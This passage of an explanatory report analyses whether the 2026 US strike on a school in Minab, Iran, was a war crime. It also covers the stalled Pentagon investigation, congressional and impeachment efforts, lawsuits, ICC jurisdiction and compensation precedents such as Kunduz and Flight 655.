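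Just Security concludes that, on the facts known in March, the strike fell well short of a war crime. The article relies mainly on the Rome Statute, which generally requires intent and knowledge, and the article says that even gross negligence is not enough. That may be right about the Rome Statute, but the article hardly considers recklessness, which lies between gross negligence and intent. Boothby likewise says that attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker intentionally directs the attack at them with the required knowledge. He does not discuss the separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

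The US military also takes the narrower view. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, it found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed war crimes, because the term was "typically reserved for intentional acts". Kumar argues that the American definition would not protect anyone from responsibility under international law.

This disagreement is partly about which law to apply. The US, Israel and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute, so customary law is the better test of whether the strike was an international crime. A US court-martial would apply American military law, under which "willfully" generally means deliberately.

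According to Just Security, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out, at least through negligence. They would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But Article 92 covers only people in uniform, so it could not be used against a civilian analyst who had left the record out of date. The charge would also not cover the deaths. Two former military lawyers whom Kumar quotes, Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham, make a similar complaint about the way the US tries war crimes as ordinary offences such as murder.

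Senior commanders can sometimes be criminally responsible for what their subordinates do. Just Security doubts that this would apply, saying that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Under the Rome Statute, however, "consciously disregarded" is the test for civilian superiors, while a military commander can be liable for crimes he or she should have known about. This difference matters little unless a subordinate committed a war crime.

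### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council created the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran in 2022, after the government cracked down on the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in custody. The mission, chaired by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published its report on the strike, A/HRC/63/61, on 17 September 2026. In it, the mission also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), so it would be hard to dismiss the mission as friendly to Tehran.

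Hossain described the evidence to the Council four days later, in a speech recorded in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission had interviewed 73 witnesses, studied satellite images, videos and photographs, consulted experts and examined 75 documents from the Iranian government. These totals cover the whole report, which also deals with the repression of protests, and Hossain did not say how much concerned Minab. The mission could not enter Iran, and some witnesses stayed away because they feared reprisals. Hossain said the findings captured only part of what had happened.

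The mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which UN inquiries treat as met when the evidence would persuade an ordinarily prudent person that something probably happened as described. A criminal conviction needs much stronger proof, though judges at the International Criminal Court use the same words as their test for issuing an arrest warrant. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

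On that standard, the mission found the US responsible for the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or civilian property. It found that US forces had aimed at the school building, and rejected the possibility that they had hit it by accident while attacking the compound. It also found that they had recklessly failed to verify what the building was. Since the building was not a military objective, the mission treated the attack as indiscriminate.

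The mission's charge that the US recklessly failed to verify the target makes sense only if the attackers did not know it was a school. News coverage made the finding about the aim point easy to misread. *UN Report*, an Antiwar.com article (Anzalone, 2026), says that the US "intentionally targeted a school building", which may sound as if someone knew that pupils were inside. In March the mission found that Israel's 2025 strike on Evin prison in Tehran was the war crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object (Al-Monitor, 2026), but it did not make that charge over Minab.

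The report also covers the strike on the sports hall in Lamerd. According to *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026), the mission found that attack disproportionate because US forces had chosen a weapon that scatters fragments over a wide area. It counted at least 178 civilians killed in the two strikes, which matches the sum of 157 deaths in Minab and 21 in Lamerd.

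Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case that the US committed war crimes. One difficulty is the word "indiscriminate", which usually describes unguided rockets or the shelling of a whole district. In Minab the US fired accurate missiles at a building it had chosen. A lawyer for the US could argue that the attack had a specific objective and that planners were wrong about what it was. The mission's defenders could answer that the law requires the objective to actually be military, because otherwise an unchecked label in a database would be enough for any attack to count as discriminate.

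The finding also attributes the crime to "the US", but recklessness is a state of mind that some individual must have had. The mission could hardly establish who knew what without the Pentagon's internal records.

*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the UN fact-finding mission wrote to Washington three times without getting an answer, and that no American official had responded to the finding by the day of publication. The Trump administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council in 2025, which may partly explain the silence. US officials had earlier said that the country would not deliberately target a school, but denying intent does not rebut an accusation of recklessness.

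### Was anyone reckless?

Lawyers who agree that recklessness is enough still disagree about what would prove it in Minab.

Amnesty International applied a stricter test for recklessness in March than the UN mission did in September. Amnesty said that if the attackers failed to identify the school, that would be gross negligence and a serious violation of the law. It reserved the word "recklessly" for a case in which they knew that a school stood beside the compound and attacked without precautions such as waiting until night. On that reasoning, old data alone would not make the strike a war crime. The mission found the failure to verify reckless in itself.

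Bo's analysis for the Asser Institute is closer to the mission's view. She says that a failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failure in Minab was so obvious, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny the people responsible at least accepted the risk. Her conclusion goes further than the public evidence supports. The school was obvious in recent images, but it is not known whether the people who approved the strike saw one.

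Kumar reports an argument by Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former special counsel at the Pentagon, and the journalist Azmat Khan. They have argued that fatal "mistakes" often result from predictable failures in the system, and that international law could treat such failures as war crimes. Commanders would then find it harder to use a known weakness in their own procedures as an excuse, but it would still be necessary to find a person who knew about the weakness and could have acted on it.

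In April, Just Security published a statement by more than 100 experts, including Hathaway. They said that the strike probably violated international humanitarian law, and that it could also be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless. Rona helped write the statement, so when he later criticized the mission, he had already accepted that a reckless strike could be criminal.

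The strongest public evidence of recklessness appeared in July, when CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Just Security had written four months earlier that commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. The reported warnings were more general. They showed that much of the data was old but apparently did not mention this school.

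A court would have to decide whether to consider the risk for one building or for the whole list of targets. Suppose again that one record in 200 was dangerously wrong. A commander who approved 1,000 unchecked targets would have a better than 99% chance of hitting at least one wrong place, which makes the decision seem reckless. But the chance for any particular building would be only 0.5%, which seems closer to negligence. It also matters how easily the risk could have been avoided, and a basic comparison of images would have taken minutes. If commanders knew that the entry for this compound was years old and refused to have it checked, the case for recklessness would be strong.

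### Iran's own obligations

Customary law also requires Iran to protect civilians from attacks by doing what is feasible to keep them away from military objectives and to avoid placing such objectives in densely populated areas. Boothby calls the school's location an apparent "clear breach" of this duty. Amnesty International agrees that Iran should not have put a school beside an IRGC compound.

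That conclusion depends on whether the compound was still a military site. If it was, Iran had about ten years to move either the school or the unit next door. If the base had closed long ago, as Minab's mayor and a former principal said, Iran did not breach the duty by keeping a school there. But then the US may not have had a lawful target in the rest of the compound.

US forces had been gathering in the region since January, so Iran could also have closed the school before the war. Negotiations were still going on in February, which makes the decision to keep schools open easier to understand. None of this shows that Iran was using the pupils as human shields, which would mean deliberately using their presence to protect a military site. Nobody has published evidence that it did so.

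Lawfire, the Duke University blog that published Boothby's article, used Iran's conduct to defend the wider campaign. Its introduction cited more than 15,000 US and Israeli strikes and about 1,400 reported Iranian deaths, and called the relatively low toll a "remarkable testament" to the attackers' efforts to avoid civilian casualties. Care in other strikes is relevant to how the US fought the war, but it does not remove the duty to verify each target.

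A breach by Iran would not release the US from its own duties. Additional Protocol I expressly states this rule for cases where a party uses civilians as shields or otherwise breaks the rules protecting them. The protection belongs to the civilians, so pupils cannot lose it because their government put their school next to a military site. Such a location should also make an attacker more careful about where the military site ends. The school's location might have explained its destruction if a missile meant for the compound had missed, but the US had aimed at the school building itself.

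## What have the investigations produced, and has anyone been held to account?

Nobody is known to have been punished for the strike. The US military has been investigating it since the first week of March 2026, but by early December it had published no findings and announced no discipline or payments to the families. Most of what is known about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials. Democrats in Congress wrote letters demanding answers, and the House blocked a Republican member's attempt to impeach Defence Secretary Hegseth. A civil case against the United States opened in Tehran in November, but the US is very unlikely to recognise any judgment.

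### The Pentagon inquiry by date

| Date in 2026 | Development | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | CENTCOM says it is looking into reports of civilian harm | Official statement |
| First week of March | Two quick damage assessments point to US forces | Leak |
| 11 March | Preliminary inquiry blames US forces and outdated data | Leak |
| 13 March | Hegseth announces a fuller investigation, led by a general from outside CENTCOM | Official statement |
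| April | The general's findings reach CENTCOM | Leak |
| 19 May | Admiral Cooper says the inquiry is "coming to an end" | Testimony to Congress |
| Mid-June | The inquiry is in its final stages | Leak |
| Early July | Nobody has ordered the usual intelligence review | Leak |
| 18 September | Officials describe several failures behind the strike | Leak |
| 9 November | The Pentagon says the investigation continues | Official statement |

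Officials have publicly confirmed little more than that there is an inquiry and it has not finished. The reported explanation of the strike, including the old target data, comes entirely from leaks.

Three US officials told Reuters that the inquiry was a 15-6 investigation, named after the Army regulation that sets out the procedure. A senior officer appoints an investigator, who interviews witnesses, collects records and writes findings and recommendations. The investigator cannot punish anyone, and the officer who receives the report can accept, change or reject it. Commanders can then use the evidence to reprimand people, remove them from their posts or begin criminal proceedings.

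Hegseth gave the inquiry some independence by choosing a general from outside CENTCOM. But the general sent the findings back to CENTCOM, whose staff had prepared the target, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a summary of CNN's reporting from 16 July. An official told CNN that CENTCOM then needed more time to trace the older mistakes.

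That explains some of the delay, but Cooper told Congress in May that the work was nearly over, and NBC News reported much the same in June. According to KABC-AM's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), a radio summary of the NBC report, the final report should show whether corrective action would follow. Members of Congress were already worried that the Pentagon would classify the findings. In Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026), Amanda Klasing asked on 25 June, "What is taking so long?" More than five months later, the Pentagon had still not given a detailed public answer.

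### The intelligence review that nobody ordered

The US military normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two are quick checks of whether the weapon hit its target, and staff finished them within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider operation. CNN's sources said this stage almost always starts right after a notable strike, but as of early July nobody had ordered it for Minab.

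The sources gave two reasons. One was that the DIA could not do its review while the outside general was investigating. This makes sense for March, but the general's findings reached CENTCOM in April, and there was still no order more than two months later. CENTCOM may have considered its own further work part of the same investigation.

The other explanation for the delay is political. In June 2025, after US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" the programme. The DIA had begun that third-stage review without an express request from CENTCOM. After news of it leaked, the White House and Hegseth were angry with the agency's leaders, and the administration later dismissed its director, General Jeffrey Kruse. One unnamed source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat, which would give officials a motive for delay, but a single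 source is not enough to show that this was the reason.

A DIA review could have explained how the entry went uncorrected, but the agency reportedly supplied the bad data, so it would have been investigating itself.

CENTCOM also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike. An official told CNN that the command had "locked down" the investigation and blocked others from looking into it. Limiting access can protect witnesses and any later prosecution, but it also meant that only a few officers could learn from the interviews while the US was still striking Iran.

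### What did Congress do?

On 11 March, 46 senators wrote to the administration asking who was responsible for the strike and whether it complied with international law. They also asked about the no-strike list, the use of AI in targeting, and how the military had protected civilians while attacking so many places on the first day. Brian Schatz, Jeanne Shaheen, Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren led the letter, which no Republican signed.

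John Fetterman was the only Democratic senator who did not sign the letter. He told Reuters that the US never intentionally targets civilians, and that everyone agreed the strike was a tragedy and should be fully investigated. The signatories also wanted an investigation, but his statement about intent does not address their questions about precautions and mistakes.

The next day 120 House Democrats, led by Jason Crow, sent Hegseth a similar letter. They asked what the military target had been, what forces had done to limit civilian harm, and what the investigation had found.

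By July the senators were asking mainly for the report itself. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a letter of 13 July in which Kirsten Gillibrand and two dozen colleagues asked the Pentagon to finish the investigation, brief Congress and disclose the findings within a week. They also asked for an unclassified version for the public and a plan with specific steps to prevent another such strike. They saw "no justification" for withholding an unclassified account. They noted that, by Iran's figures, the strike caused more civilian deaths than any other single US military incident since the 1991 bombing of a shelter in Iraq, which killed more than 400 people.

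A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing" and that there were no updates. The one-week deadline passed without publication.

The Pentagon did not have to answer any of these letters. Congress can subpoena documents, but in 2026 the president's party held the majority and controlled the committees that issue subpoenas. The strongest formal challenge to Hegseth came from a Republican, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who introduced eight articles of impeachment on 9 November. Massie told reporters "There's no fog of war on the first day," and his fourth article alleged that Hegseth's changes to the Pentagon's civilian-protection system had contributed to the deaths at the school.

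Other articles in the resolution covered military operations in Venezuela, Yemen and international waters, according to Parry (2026) in *Hegseth impeachment push*. Hegseth called the resolution a "farce" and "sabotage", and said the articles would "criminalize the warfighters who execute lawful orders". That poorly describes the article on Minab, which accused Hegseth himself over decisions he made in office. Trump praised Hegseth's defence and called Massie "a TOTAL LOSER".

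Kime (2026) reported in *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* that on 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles of impeachment against Hegseth to its Judiciary Committee. This avoided a direct vote on the charges. If four members had switched sides, the motion would have failed, but the House would still have had to vote on impeachment, and removing Hegseth would then have required two-thirds of the Senate. Because the vote covered all eight articles, it is weak evidence of what members thought of the strike on the school.

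Massie said he would not bring another resolution, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution* (2026). The articles will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless the committee acts first.

### The lawsuits

On 6 December, Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported that social media users were calling for accountability after "the filing of a lawsuit". It did not identify the plaintiffs, defendants, court or claims, and no court papers or established independent news outlet is known to have confirmed those details.

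The 6 December item may have referred to a civil case in Tehran, though it could refer to another case. Al-Alam, Iran's Arabic-language state news channel, reported that Branch 55 of a Tehran court for international claims held its first hearing on 24 November. Families of the dead are suing the US government, its president and Israeli leaders for material, moral and punitive damages. Six days later, Press TV's *‘They never came home’* (2026) described families' testimony at the hearing. These details come from Iranian state media.

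The judge, named as Hosseinzadeh, justified hearing the claim by citing Iran's constitutional guarantee of access to the courts, an Iranian law requiring the government to seek compensation for damage caused by the US, and the rights to life and security in international human rights documents. He relied mainly on reciprocity to overcome state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally cannot try another country. He argued that because the US had repeatedly disregarded the immunity of Iranian officials, Iran could disregard US immunity.

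There is some basis for this complaint. In 1996 Congress created an exception that lets victims sue countries the US has designated as sponsors of terrorism, and American courts have since awarded billions of dollars against Iran. Press TV's *Iran’s $290bn legal offensive* (2026) puts Iranian judgments against the US at more than $290 billion. But other countries do not have to accept either side's exceptions, and the Tehran court has no practical way to make the US pay. Iran could seize American-linked property within its reach. In 2024 its judiciary ordered about $50 million of oil confiscated from a tanker chartered by Chevron, after patients sued over US sanctions.

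According to Al-Alam, the judge said the case concerned 168 deaths, although Minab's prosecutor had reduced the official toll to 156 in April. Damages normally depend on who died and who their heirs are, so the court will need to explain the 12 additional deaths.

Iran says it is also going to court abroad. Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026) suggests in its headline that all five cases had been filed by 22 November. A Serbian news item, *Iran pokrenuo pravne postupke u SAD i četiri evropske zemlje zbog napada* (2026), reports that Majid Ansari, Iran's vice-president for legal affairs, said the government had sent evidence to courts in the five countries, but only some proceedings had begun and others were still being registered. No independent confirmation of these cases is known.

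Two earlier legal actions are also easy to mistake for court cases against the US. In May, Allameh Tabataba'i University's *Last Bell from Paradise* (2026) announced a criminal complaint that organisers had presented at a seminar in Tehran. It concerns the attack on the school and the clinic. A complaint asks the authorities to investigate and does not mean anyone faces charges. The other action, described in *International lawsuit demands truth, accountability for war crimes perpetrators in Iran’s Minab* (2026), is a petition to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, UN bodies and national prosecutors.

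### Could the families sue in the United States?

Victims' families could sue the US government, but the suit would probably fail before a judge considered the evidence. People can sue the government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many claims for negligence by federal employees, but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims from combat activities in wartime. Suing Hegseth or an officer personally would not avoid these exclusions, because the law generally lets the government take an employee's place in a negligence case.

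After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iranian relatives of the victims sued the US and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. It applied the combat exception even though Congress had not declared war, and it also rejected the claims against the companies. Palantir would probably rely on *Koohi* if families sued over Maven, though US courts disagree about how far the exception protects contractors.

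Another obstacle is that judges are reluctant to review a decision to attack. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed their case, *El-Shifa v. United States*, because it would have required judges to reassess the president's reasons for choosing the target. Minab differs in that officials have reportedly blamed an error in the records. The families could argue that a court can decide whether someone checked a file without judging military policy. They would still have to overcome the bars in the Tort Claims Act.

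Civil cases in Europe would meet a similar barrier. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, ruled that a country's immunity in foreign civil courts covers its armed forces' conduct in war, even when the plaintiffs allege grave violations. Some European countries do allow criminal investigations of individuals for war crimes committed anywhere, but a serving president has immunity from foreign courts, and prosecutors would need suspects' names and evidence that the Pentagon holds.

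### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can normally try crimes committed in a member country or by its citizens. Neither Iran nor the US is a member. The UN Security Council could refer the case anyway, but the US can veto a referral.

Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over events on its territory without joining the court, though it is not known to have done so. If it made the acceptance retroactive, the court could in principle investigate Americans. But Iran could not limit the investigation to American conduct, so its own officials would also be at risk. It might choose a starting date after the crackdown on protesters in January 2026, but the court could still investigate officials for later crimes.

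The petition therefore asks for more than the prosecutor can currently do. According to the text in Iran Daily, it seeks an urgent investigation of war crimes, crimes against humanity and the crime of aggression (an illegal use of force by a state's leaders). Even if Iran accepted jurisdiction, the court's rules would bar it from prosecuting citizens of a non-member country such as the US for aggression.

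A genuine American investigation could also keep the case out of the court, which is supposed to act only when countries are unwilling or unable to. The longer the Pentagon goes without publishing anything, the harder it becomes to show that its inquiry is genuine. Judges and prosecutors would also risk sanctions themselves, as the Trump administration has already sanctioned court officials over other cases.

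### Could the US pay without admitting liability?

The US could pay the families without a lawsuit. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to relatives of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At the lower rate, compensation for the 120 pupils killed in Minab would total $18 million, before adjusting for inflation.

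That settlement ended a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice under three treaties. Iran has less leverage now because two of those treaties dealt with civil aviation, and in 2018 the US withdrew from the third, a 1955 friendship treaty. Without a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction, Iran would need American consent to bring a case over the school.

The military also makes much smaller condolence payments. After the 2015 attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, it paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. At those rates, payments for 156 deaths and 95 injuries in Minab would total about $1.2 million. In 2019 Congress authorized the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on such payments, so money would not have been the main obstacle.

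The law, however, allows payments only to people considered friendly to the US, and some of the parents worked for the IRGC, which Washington lists as a terrorist organisation. US sanctions also make it difficult to send money to Iran. The US government could grant an exemption, but it would first have to acknowledge these deaths. China has pledged $200,000 through its Red Cross as condolences and compensation for the victims and their families, or about $1,300 for each person killed if the families of the dead received all of it.

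### How does this compare with Kunduz?

| | Kunduz | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 156 |
| President's early response | Obama apologised after four days | Trump blamed Iran after seven |
| First official public findings | After 53 days | None after 280 days |
| Investigation report | Redacted version after 209 days | Not published |
| Discipline | 16 people | None announced |
| Payments to victims | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury | None announced |

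(The figures for Minab run to 5 December 2026.)

The Kunduz investigation was also a 15-6 inquiry led by a general from outside the command responsible. The published version, more than 3,000 pages long, showed that the hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircrew had taken off without a full briefing and could not get the list in flight. The coordinates for the real target, a Taliban-held building, led them to an open field, so they relied on a verbal description of the building and picked out the hospital instead. Outsiders could follow the mistake step by step and argue about who was to blame.

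The military reprimanded, counselled or retrained most of the 16, who included a general, and removed one officer from command. None faced criminal charges. Doctors Without Borders said this was out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. Kunduz is therefore a much stronger precedent for publishing what happened than for punishing it. After the 2021 strike on a family in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted its mistake within three weeks and disciplined nobody.

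The Minab investigation might take longer than the Kunduz one because the error reportedly passed through several organisations over a period of years, whereas the main decisions in Kunduz involved one aircraft and a small group of commanders over a few hours. The US also has no access to the site in Iran, but much of the evidence about the target record is in American databases, which investigators can read without visiting Minab.

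The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer comparison when it comes to discipline, because it also began with bad intelligence. The CIA took about 11 months to dismiss one officer and reprimand six others, so the lack of punishments over Minab after nine months is not unusual in itself. But American officials publicly explained the Belgrade error within three months.

Punishing someone over Minab would also mean acknowledging that US forces hit the school, and President Trump said in June that he did not believe they had. Trump could pardon anyone a court-martial convicted. In 2019 he pardoned two Army officers, one convicted of murder in Afghanistan and one awaiting trial, after Hegseth, then a television host, campaigned for them.

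The Pentagon still has time to act. Military law generally allows two years to impose minor punishment without a trial and five years to begin a court-martial for offences such as dereliction of duty. For decisions made on the day of the strike, the deadlines are February 2028 and February 2031. They are earlier for mistakes made before the war, and it is probably already too late to punish an officer who overlooked the school in a review in 2019 or 2020.
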